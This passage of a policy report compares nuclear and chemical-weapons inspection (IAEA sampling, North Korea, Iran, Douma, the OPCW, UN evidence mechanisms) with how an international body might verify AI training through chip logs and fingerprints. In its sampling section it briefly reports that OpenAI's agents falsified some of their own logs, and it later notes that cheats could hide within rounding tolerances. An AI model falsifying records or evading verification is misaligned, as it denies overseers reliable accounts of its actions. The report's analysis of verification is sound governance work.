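N is the number of items, d is the number that the state has falsified, β is the accepted chance of missing all the false ones, and n is the size of the sample. Suppose there are 200 containers and the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing every false one, so β = 0.1. If eight containers are false:

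n = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)) ≈ 200 × (1 − 0.75) = 50

If only one is false:

n = 200 × (1 − 0.1) = 180

Inspectors do not know how many containers a state has falsified, but they can work out how many it would have to falsify to get enough material for a bomb. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough. If each container holds 3.2 kg, a state would have to empty eight of them. It could instead take a little from every container, so inspectors also measure a few containers very precisely.

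For an AI data centre, the size of the sample depends on what the inspectors count. If a company declares 200 training runs and has falsified the record of one, they have to check 180 records to have a 90% chance of finding it. But a large training run uses many chips for weeks. Suppose that the data centre has 100,000 AI chips, each with its own log, and that 1,000 of the chips worked on a secret model:

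n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)) ≈ 230

Checking the logs of 230 chips would therefore be as effective as checking 180 of the 200 training records, and would probably take much less work. Inspectors should sample the kind of item that a cheat would have to falsify in large numbers.

The formula assumes that checking a false item always exposes it. That is reasonable for an empty uranium container but not yet for computer logs, as OpenAI's agents showed when they falsified some of their own. The formula also assumes that the list of items is complete. An undeclared second data centre is not counted in N, so sampling from the first will not reveal it.

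### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site that the IAEA had inspected regularly. The earlier inspectors had checked the material that Iraq declared, in the buildings where Iraq said it was, and had found no cause for alarm.

The agency then began to look for things that states had not declared. It used more satellite images and more intelligence from member states, and its inspectors began to swab surfaces for tiny particles that can reveal work with uranium. In 1997 its Board of Governors approved the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare more, including their uranium mines and production of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They must also give inspectors complementary access to places where they have declared no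 nuclear material.

The protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024, more than 25 years after it was approved, 182 states had full safeguards agreements, and 137 of these also had the protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137, which is well under half of the states with full agreements. In another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. It could also vouch only for declared material in 31 states without the protocol.

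### North Korea's refusal in 1993

When inspectors suspect a breach, they report to the agency's director general, who reports to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has not complied with its agreement, the agency's statute requires the Board to report this to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto them.

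North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium to the IAEA in 1992, but the agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had more. Inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, because the waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had produced. North Korea refused, saying that the buildings were military.

According to a United Nations account, Hans Blix, the director general, formally demanded a special inspection, which North Korea rejected. The Board endorsed his demand on 25 February 1993, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. On 11 May the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, for a resolution that urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

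North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The inspectors did their job well, exposing a false declaration with only a few samples. But a legal right to enter a site achieves little if the state is willing to break the agreement and the Security Council won't punish it. The agency has not demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since, which suggests that its leaders drew the same conclusion. A director general who demands one and is refused may lose the access the agency already has.

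### Iran since June 2025

The recent dispute with Iran also began with samples. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors visited three sites Iran had not declared, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each, according to a statement by the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi. Western officials suspect the particles are left over from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, as ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) explains. Iran says its nuclear programme is entirely peaceful. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

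On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared sites was non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did so on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for their safety.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) shows that inspectors knew far less a year after the attacks than they had before them.

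| Subject | On 13 June 2025 | In June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total enriched uranium | An estimated 9,874.9 kg | Size and whereabouts unknown |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | An estimated 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Size and whereabouts unknown |
| Enrichment plants | Access to three, and a first visit to a fourth planned for that day | No access, and the exact location of the fourth unknown |
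| Centrifuges | No access to the workshops since February 2021 | Still unknown |
| Bushehr power plant | Under regular inspection | Inspected on 1–3 June |

Uranium enriched to 60% needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, which is about 90%. Grossi has said that Iran's 440.9 kg of this material could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA's monitoring equipment removed, and the agency has acknowledged that it can never restore its continuous record of how many centrifuges Iran has made since (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors could still measure the uranium if Iran let them in and they could find it all. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its 60% enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

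Several attempts to restore access failed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November, on the same day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites.

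On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding of June 2025, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which proposed the resolution, argued that the agency's statute had required the report since that finding and that the Board had waited to give Iran more time (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). When the Board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council imposed a series of sanctions. Russia and China would probably veto new sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

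Iran blames its refusal on the attacks. Its foreign ministry denied any non-compliance and complained that the resolution ignored the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). Its ambassador to the agency called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian has said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

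The safety argument has some force during a war, but it does not fully explain Iran's refusal to give inspectors access. Iran has also often kept them out of the 13 declared facilities that the agency says the June 2025 attacks did not affect. Grossi has repeatedly said that no technical reason prevents inspections of the damaged sites. Iran's safeguards agreement also does not allow Iran to suspend it.

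Little had changed by late November. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The agency was "increasingly concerned" about the fourth enrichment plant and still did not know whether it contained any nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Its inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous three months (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

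An AI inspectorate could lose track of chips in the same way, and a year without inspections would be more than enough time to train a dangerous model. Iran's experience may also discourage other governments from fully declaring their most important data centres. Inspection did not protect Iran's nuclear sites from attack, whether or not the inspectors' information played any part.

### Proposals to copy the agency for AI

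OpenAI made the best-known early proposal in a short post in May 2023, written by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of its leaders. *Governance of superintelligence* said the world would probably need something like the IAEA for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards, and restrict how they used their models. The post suggested tracking computing power and energy use. It also said the agency should concentrate on the gravest risks and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. It did not explain how inspectors would get into a country that did not want them.

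The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, went much further. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the United States and China would lead. It would:

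- ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the Illinois threshold
- require states to declare and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations
- put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, under monitoring
- restrict research that would let developers get more from the same computing power.

The limits on chips and training fit together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would therefore need:

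10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring would take too long to reach the limit set by the ban. However, someone could secretly connect many of these groups, so inspectors would also have to look for such connections.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, analyses several possible agreements and how rival states could verify them. It concludes that states could verify many of these without speculative new technology, although the more demanding ones would need substantial investment and preparation. The report doesn't argue for a particular treaty, so it is also useful to people who think MIRI's limits are far too strict.

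### What AI inspectors would count

An AI inspectorate would count chips first. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the best ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later check that the chip was where its owner claimed. Large data centres also use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide from satellites.

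Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training runs:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer gives the inspectors a record of each training run, including the data and settings it used.
3. The inspectors pick some chips at random and read their fingerprints.
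4. They repeat small parts of the declared training to see whether it produces the same fingerprints.
5. They track the supply of chips, so that the developer can't train a secret model on undeclared ones.

The third step uses the sampling described earlier. A developer that trained a large secret model would have to explain the fingerprints on thousands of chips, so inspectors would probably catch it by checking a fairly small sample.

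According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies needed for verification. The paper describes six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor chips from outside, and help from staff and whistleblowers.

| Method | What it could show | What is not ready |
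|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | How many chips a state has and where they should be | A reliable record of chips sold before the register began, or smuggled |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are | A way to find small or scattered groups of chips |
| Logs inside chips | What each chip has worked on | Chips that can resist tampering by a government that owns them |
| Monitors on network cables | Whether chips are working together on a large training run | Devices that both sides trust not to spy or miss anything |
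| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the developer's record is true | A computer that inspectors trust and that will not leak the model |

An honest repeat of a calculation may not match the original exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they perform operations. If inspectors allow for small differences, a cheat might hide something within them.

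Inspectors would also have to check how models are run, not only how they are trained. Developers now use a great deal of computing power to run models, and an agreement about how a state may use AI would have to cover this. Checking it would probably require an audit at AAL-4, which is not yet feasible.

### Why the UN's scientific panel is not an inspectorate

The United Nations already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The panel covers only non-military AI. It publishes a yearly report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, in which it must not tell governments what to do.

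The UN's scientific panel on AI resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research but does not measure any factory's emissions. It has no treaty to enforce and no right to enter a data centre, demand a company's records or find that a state has broken a rule. It could still help an inspectorate, because states would need some agreement about the dangers before they negotiated limits. An earlier UN advisory body considered a full AI agency in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It did not recommend one then but thought states might need one if the risks became more serious.

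### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are hard to make, countable and necessary for the most dangerous work, and their supply depends on a few companies. Controlling uranium requires watching reactors, mines and a small number of enrichment plants, but millions of advanced chips are already in ordinary commercial use, and they also run chatbots, film effects and medical research.

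Accounting that detects missing uranium would not detect the theft of a trained model, because copying a model leaves the original in place. The weights of a large model fit on a portable drive, and a copy could leave the country without any change in the accounts. Supporters of an inspectorate reply that the inspectors should control training, which happens before there is anything to copy, and that running millions of copies still takes many chips. This is a good answer for the largest systems, but it does not help with a stolen model that can do serious harm on a few hundred chips, or with models whose developers have published the weights.

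The capability developers can get from each chip also rises, as chips get faster and training methods improve. A treaty can deal with faster chips by limiting computing power instead of the number of chips, as MIRI's draft does. Better training methods are harder to account for. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to match a model that had taken about 2.3 × 10²⁵ three years earlier. The physics of a nuclear bomb does not change like this, and the IAEA has used the same 25 kg figure for decades.

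An AI inspectorate would therefore have to keep lowering its limits or, as MIRI proposes, restrict research. Lowering the limits would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection each year. Restricting research would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and probably much harder to verify, since a small team can develop a better training method without a large data centre.

The hardest part of setting up an AI inspectorate would be getting rival states to admit inspectors. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers allow inspections only under voluntary agreements, and the agency's conclusions about them cover only selected facilities. An AI inspectorate that treated the United States and China the same way would miss most of the leading developers, so it would have to apply its strictest rules to the countries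 most able to refuse them.

The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. Both wanted to know what the other had, and neither had to rely on an international body's goodwill. But inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. It is also easier to inspect a missile than an AI model without learning much about how it works. Someone who can read a model's weights can steal it, which is why the proposals rely heavily on sealed devices and trusted computers.

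The NPT also promised countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections. An AI treaty might offer access to advanced models or chips. That would appeal to smaller countries, but the United States and China would need a different reason to join, most plausibly that each fears the other's AI, or losing control of its own, more than it fears inspections.

### The American and Chinese positions

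In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring features that would verify the location of advanced chips, to keep them out of countries such as China. The same technology could one day help an inspectorate count chips, but a system that one country designed to restrict its rival would be a poor basis for mutual trust.

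China prefers to work through international institutions. Also in July 2025, it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that supported the UN's role, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. The plan emphasises shared standards, cooperation on safety and help for developing countries. It does not propose letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

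Beijing has also been wary of monitoring devices inside chips. Days after the American plan appeared, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips, made for the Chinese market, contained tracking or remote shutdown features. Nvidia denied that they did. A chip that sends data to an international agency would raise the same suspicion unless Chinese engineers could examine its design and confirm that it sent data to nobody else.

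## Chemical weapons and atrocity investigators facing uncooperative states

A government that shuts out nuclear inspectors can prevent them from learning how much uranium it has. Governments also shut out investigators of chemical attacks and atrocities, but these investigators often have more evidence. An attack leaves survivors, videos and contaminated rubble, and some of this evidence gets out of the country even when investigators cannot enter.

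The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned the production, possession and use of these weapons since 1997. Its inspectors have a stronger legal right of entry than those of almost any other international body, but its member states have never used the strongest part of that right.

### Routine inspections, challenge inspections and managed access

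In a routine inspection, the OPCW checks what a state has declared, including chemical plants that could make ingredients for weapons. The American Chemical Society counts over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, and describes them as cooperative. Inspectors visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

Any member can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The 41 states on the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, so the deadline for entry can fall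 as little as five days after the notice.

An inspected state may have secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires it to give inspectors access to establish the relevant facts, but also lets it protect sensitive installations, a compromise called managed access. Officials may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers, limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals, or let inspectors enter only a limited number of rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. If the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way.

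Suppose that a military laboratory has 40 rooms, and its government says that they contain secret radar parts. Officials cover the parts and let the inspectors swab any ten rooms. If four of the 40 rooms have traces of nerve agent, the chance of missing all four is:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

The inspectors therefore have about a 70% chance of finding the nerve agent, and they learn nothing about the radar.

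No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and no request appears to have become public since. In the treaty's first five years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, but never asked for an inspection. An accuser has several reasons to hesitate. It has to name a site, which may expose its intelligence sources. The accused state has time to clean up and could demand an inspection in return, and an inspection that finds nothing would help to clear its name. The first request will also look more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused. Members have gentler options. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has resolved lapses with measures such as informal clarification and technical assistance.

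In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in response to a chemical attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. A request would have put Syria under a clear legal duty to open the sites, and a refusal would have been informative. But a request could hardly have protected anyone in the short term, and inspecting a laboratory would not have shown who had attacked Douma.

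### Three mandates for Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared a stockpile, and other countries destroyed the chemicals it gave up. But reports of attacks continued, many involving chlorine, a common industrial chemical that the convention bans only as a weapon. Three bodies investigated these reports in turn.

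| Body | Who created it | What it could decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission, 2014 | The OPCW's director-general | Whether someone had used a chemical weapon | It could not name the attacker. |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015 | The UN Security Council | Who was responsible | It needed the Council to keep renewing it. |
| Investigation and Identification Team, 2018 | A vote of the OPCW's members | Who was responsible, in cases the joint mechanism had not resolved | It cannot compel evidence or rule on guilt. |

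The OPCW's director-general can start an inquiry without a member's request. The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that OPCW teams can deploy in under 24 hours. Limiting the Fact-Finding Mission to whether a chemical attack had happened made it easier for Syria to accept, but left open the most important question, which was who was responsible.

The joint mechanism of the OPCW and the UN could identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and it blamed both the Syrian government and the Islamic State group. On 24 October 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal. Two days later the mechanism held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more attempts to renew it in November, and the mechanism closed. Analysts later told OPCW investigators that a rise in reported chemical attacks in early 2018 might be connected with the closure.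 The major offensive that the Syrian army began that winter could also explain the rise.

No state has a veto in the OPCW's full conference of members. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

### How the team investigated Douma

On the evening of 7 April 2018, two yellow gas cylinders hit apartment buildings in Douma, the last rebel-held city in the area. Dozens of people died in one building, and the other was empty. The Fact-Finding Mission reached the buildings and took samples at least two weeks after the attack, while Russian military police controlled security there. It found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

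The Investigation and Identification Team took up the case in January 2021, but Syria never let it visit. According to OPCW (2023), the team relied on evidence from elsewhere. It reviewed over 19,000 files, statements from 66 witnesses and data on 70 samples, and engaged ten outside experts. It contacted 27 of the witnesses itself and took the other statements from earlier inquiries. Specialists checked where and when the videos were filmed.

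The cylinders were missing, so the team had to rely on photographs, measurements and fragments that the earlier mission had collected. Syria had told the OPCW in May 2018 that it had moved the cylinders to a secure place for its own investigation. In July 2021 it reported that a military attack on the site had destroyed them.

For each sample, the OPCW kept a chain of custody, a record of everyone who had held it and when. Staff gave samples codes and tamper-proof seals. Before sending the samples to outside laboratories, they added control samples with known contents so they could detect a laboratory's mistakes. The laboratories checked the seal numbers on arrival.

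One important piece of concrete came from a third party, who had collected it the day after the attack. The team reconstructed its history up to 24 July 2018, when an OPCW-approved laboratory received it. A sceptic might suspect tampering during those three and a half months, but the conclusion does not depend on the third party's honesty, because the mission's own samples from the other building contained the same telltale compound.

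The team found phenols with four chlorine atoms in concrete from the room below one cylinder, and in a pillow cover and wall paint near the other. This was evidence against the claim by Syria and Russia that rebels had faked the attack, perhaps with household bleach. Bleach can attach up to three chlorine atoms to phenols, which occur in many materials. Chemists had not documented it attaching a fourth, which takes concentrated chlorine gas.

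The team tested this and other explanations against the evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels spread bleach | Concrete, wood, fabric, paint and a copper wire | The compounds pointed to chlorine gas, and their levels fell with distance from the cylinder. |
| Old pesticides left the compounds | The pesticide's main ingredient, and a sample from 20 metres away | The ingredient was absent, and so were the telltale compounds in the distant sample. |
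| Rebels brought in the bodies of people killed elsewhere | Videos, witness accounts and two models of how the gas spread | The bodies had no visible wounds, and lay where the models predicted deaths. |
| Someone put the cylinders in place by hand | Damage, test drops and almost 80,000 simulated trajectories | The damage fitted falls from at least 175 and 140 metres. |
| Rebels fired the cylinders from the ground | The cylinders' size and design | They were too large for the known improvised rockets and had no trace of a motor. |
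| A helicopter dropped them | Flight observations, satellite images and witnesses | At least five helicopters of a suitable type were circling over the city at the time. |

The pattern of compounds in the wood would have been especially hard to fake. Conifer wood from both buildings contained two compounds that chlorine gas produces together, and scientists had not published this effect before the attack. A forger would have had to treat the wood with bleach and acid separately, rinse it thoroughly in between, and guess which pieces inspectors would take.

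### What the team concluded

The team applied the "reasonable grounds" standard, which requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. International fact-finding bodies commonly use this standard, which is well below the criminal one. On that basis, the team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people, whom the team had identified by name. The helicopter had flown from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit.

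The team could not determine whether there had been one helicopter or two, or who had given the order. At least two sources said that the Tiger Forces' commander had requested chlorine munitions that evening and that Jamil Hassan, the head of air force intelligence, had passed the request on. The team did not rely on these accounts because it could not corroborate them well enough.

The evidence that chlorine came from the cylinders is stronger than the evidence about whose helicopter dropped them. Both Syria and Russia flew that type of helicopter during the offensive. The team cited the Syrian squadron at Dumayr, take-offs from there that matched the sightings over Douma, and two earlier attacks in which it had found that Syrian helicopters dropped similar cylinders. It had no information implicating Russia. The inference that the helicopter was Syrian is reasonable, but flight records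 could have settled the question, and neither government supplied them.

### The objections from Syria and Russia

Russia argued that Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over towns, because rebels could shoot them down. The team calculated that the second cylinder fell from an aircraft flying below 1,000 metres. It replied that the attack took place after sunset, when helicopters are harder to see, and that pilots and military analysts considered that height entirely feasible.

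Both governments said that a chemical attack would have been militarily and politically pointless. But the rebels in Douma agreed to surrender the morning after the attack, and people with knowledge of the negotiations told the team that the attack had played a key part in that decision.

The OPCW inspector Ian Henderson also judged, in a document leaked in 2019, that the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from the air. The later team commissioned new experts, tests and simulations. It found that the hole in one roof was large enough for the cylinder, and that the cylinder could have bounced off the floor onto the bed where it was filmed. Syria and Russia offered no concrete evidence of staging when the team asked for it. Russia had accepted in 2019 that the cylinders might have contained chlorine.

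Russia argued that the 2018 vote had exceeded the conference's powers and that members therefore did not have to cooperate. The treaty does not expressly create a team to name attackers, but it makes the conference responsible for reviewing compliance, and its annex requires investigators to report anything that might identify a weapon's origin. Russia was entitled to dispute the conference's authority, but that legal dispute does not affect whether the investigators' chemical findings are correct.

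Syria had dismissed an earlier report, on the town of Saraqib, as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

The findings had consequences even without Syria's agreement. The team's first report, in April 2020, was the first formal accusation by OPCW staff that a member had used chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the conference suspended its voting rights. This was the first such penalty for any member, but it did not make Syria cooperate.

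### What inspectors have found since December 2024

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the OPCW in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that, besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, over 100 more may have played some part in the chemical weapons programme. By late May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 sites, interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of boxes of documents. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

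Inspectors gained access too late to examine some of the evidence. By the time they visited a site near Aleppo in January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. War in the region also forced the inspectors to leave Syria for several weeks in the spring.

In January 2026 the Investigation and Identification Team published its first report with Syria's cooperation. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder near Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people, according to *Syria* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Ahram Online's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* reports that the OPCW welcomed the "full and unfettered access" it had received. The finding closely resembles those the team had reached from abroad, which lends some support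 to its earlier methods, though the same team investigated all the cases.

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights and approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared weapons (Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)). As of late May Syria had completed none of the three measures the OPCW originally set as conditions, but members had agreed in November 2025 to let the Council take progress into account. The decision rewarded a government for revealing its predecessor's secrets, but it also meant enforcing the original conditions less strictly. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation, according to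 *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency.

### The UN mechanisms for Syria and Myanmar

The OPCW can name an attacker but cannot put anyone on trial, so it has to pass its evidence to the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism for Syria, a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors. The UN General Assembly created this mechanism in December 2016 by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, and in 2014 Russia and China had vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have given the court jurisdiction.

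The UN Human Rights Council, whose 47 member states also have no veto, set up a similar mechanism for Myanmar in September 2018. UN investigators had just called for the country's generals to be investigated for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Neither Syria's government at the time nor Myanmar's let the investigators in.

Both mechanisms therefore began by collecting evidence abroad. They interview refugees and defectors, obtain satellite images, and gather files from governments, companies and human rights groups. In 2020, for example, Facebook gave the Myanmar mechanism data from removed accounts linked to the country's military. Investigators store each original digital file with a record of its source and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. They also record what each witness has consented to, since a court may want the witness's statement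 many years later.

The mechanisms can refuse to share evidence with a court that does not offer a fair trial or might impose the death penalty. This protects defendants and witnesses, but may prevent the mechanisms from helping courts in the country where the crimes happened.

The Myanmar mechanism has given evidence to the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor applied in November 2024 for an arrest warrant against the country's military leader, Min Aung Hlaing. It has also supported The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice and a criminal case in Argentina. The Syria mechanism has assisted prosecutors in several European countries, including France. In May 2024 a Paris court convicted Jamil Hassan, the intelligence chief named in the Douma report, of complicity in crimes against humanity over the deaths of a French-Syrian father and son. He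 was tried in his absence, on charges unrelated to chemical weapons. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much a mechanism's files contributed to a conviction, because much of the exchange with prosecutors is confidential.

### The proposal for a permanent mechanism

The UN has created more than a dozen such investigations, each with its own vote, budget and staff. *Is It Time to Create a Standing Independent Investigative Mechanism (SIIM)?* (Abbott and Zia-Zarifi, 2019) raised the idea of a permanent body. Abbott and Zia-Zarifi both worked for the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers that promotes human rights. Its *Options for the establishment of a Standing Independent Investigative Mechanism (SIIM)* (2022) sets out the plan in detail.

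The document gives examples of problems with current investigations. The UN's mission on Libya took nine months to begin its investigation, partly because of a hiring freeze. The commission on Ukraine had a mandate to gather evidence for criminal trials but expected only about 20 staff, and one of its members called the task "completely unrealistic". In October 2021 the Human Rights Council unexpectedly voted to end the investigation in Yemen, leaving it unclear who would look after its evidence.

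A permanent body would have investigators, lawyers, secure data storage and witness protection ready before a crisis. It would have two functions:

1. It would investigate situations referred to it and keep the evidence for future trials.
2. It would lend specialists to other UN inquiries that asked for help.

Either a UN body or an independent panel of experts could start an investigation. The Commission prefers to keep politics out of this decision, because victims in one country may currently get a much stronger inquiry than victims in another. A diplomat told it that the drafters of one mandate had aimed for a weaker version of the Syria and Myanmar mechanisms because it was more likely to pass. The Commission's second choice is a permanent support service that could not open cases itself. This would save on start-up costs, but every new investigation would still need a vote.

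Some resistance comes from governments that object to such investigations in principle. Russia argued that the General Assembly had no power to create the Syria mechanism, much as it later rejected the OPCW's attribution team. Others accuse the UN of choosing its targets politically. An interview with Santiago Cantón, the Commission's secretary general, on the blog Human Rights Defenders mentions this complaint and presents the permanent body as a way to make investigations easier to trigger. An independent panel would be a good answer to the charge of bias. But it would also prevent governments from defeating an inquiry by lobbying other states, so those most likely to be investigated have the strongest reason to oppose it.

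Other objections are more practical. A permanent body would cost money between crises, when the UN already struggles to pay for its existing inquiries. It could also become complacent, and the Commission itself wants temporary inquiries to continue because they bring in new people and regional expertise. Supporters reply that creating each mechanism separately is expensive too. Inkstick's *The US Should Back the Creation of a Standing Independent Investigative Mechanism* cites the diplomatic effort each resolution takes, as well as the delay and cost of starting up. No UN body appears to have adopted the proposal as of early December 2026.
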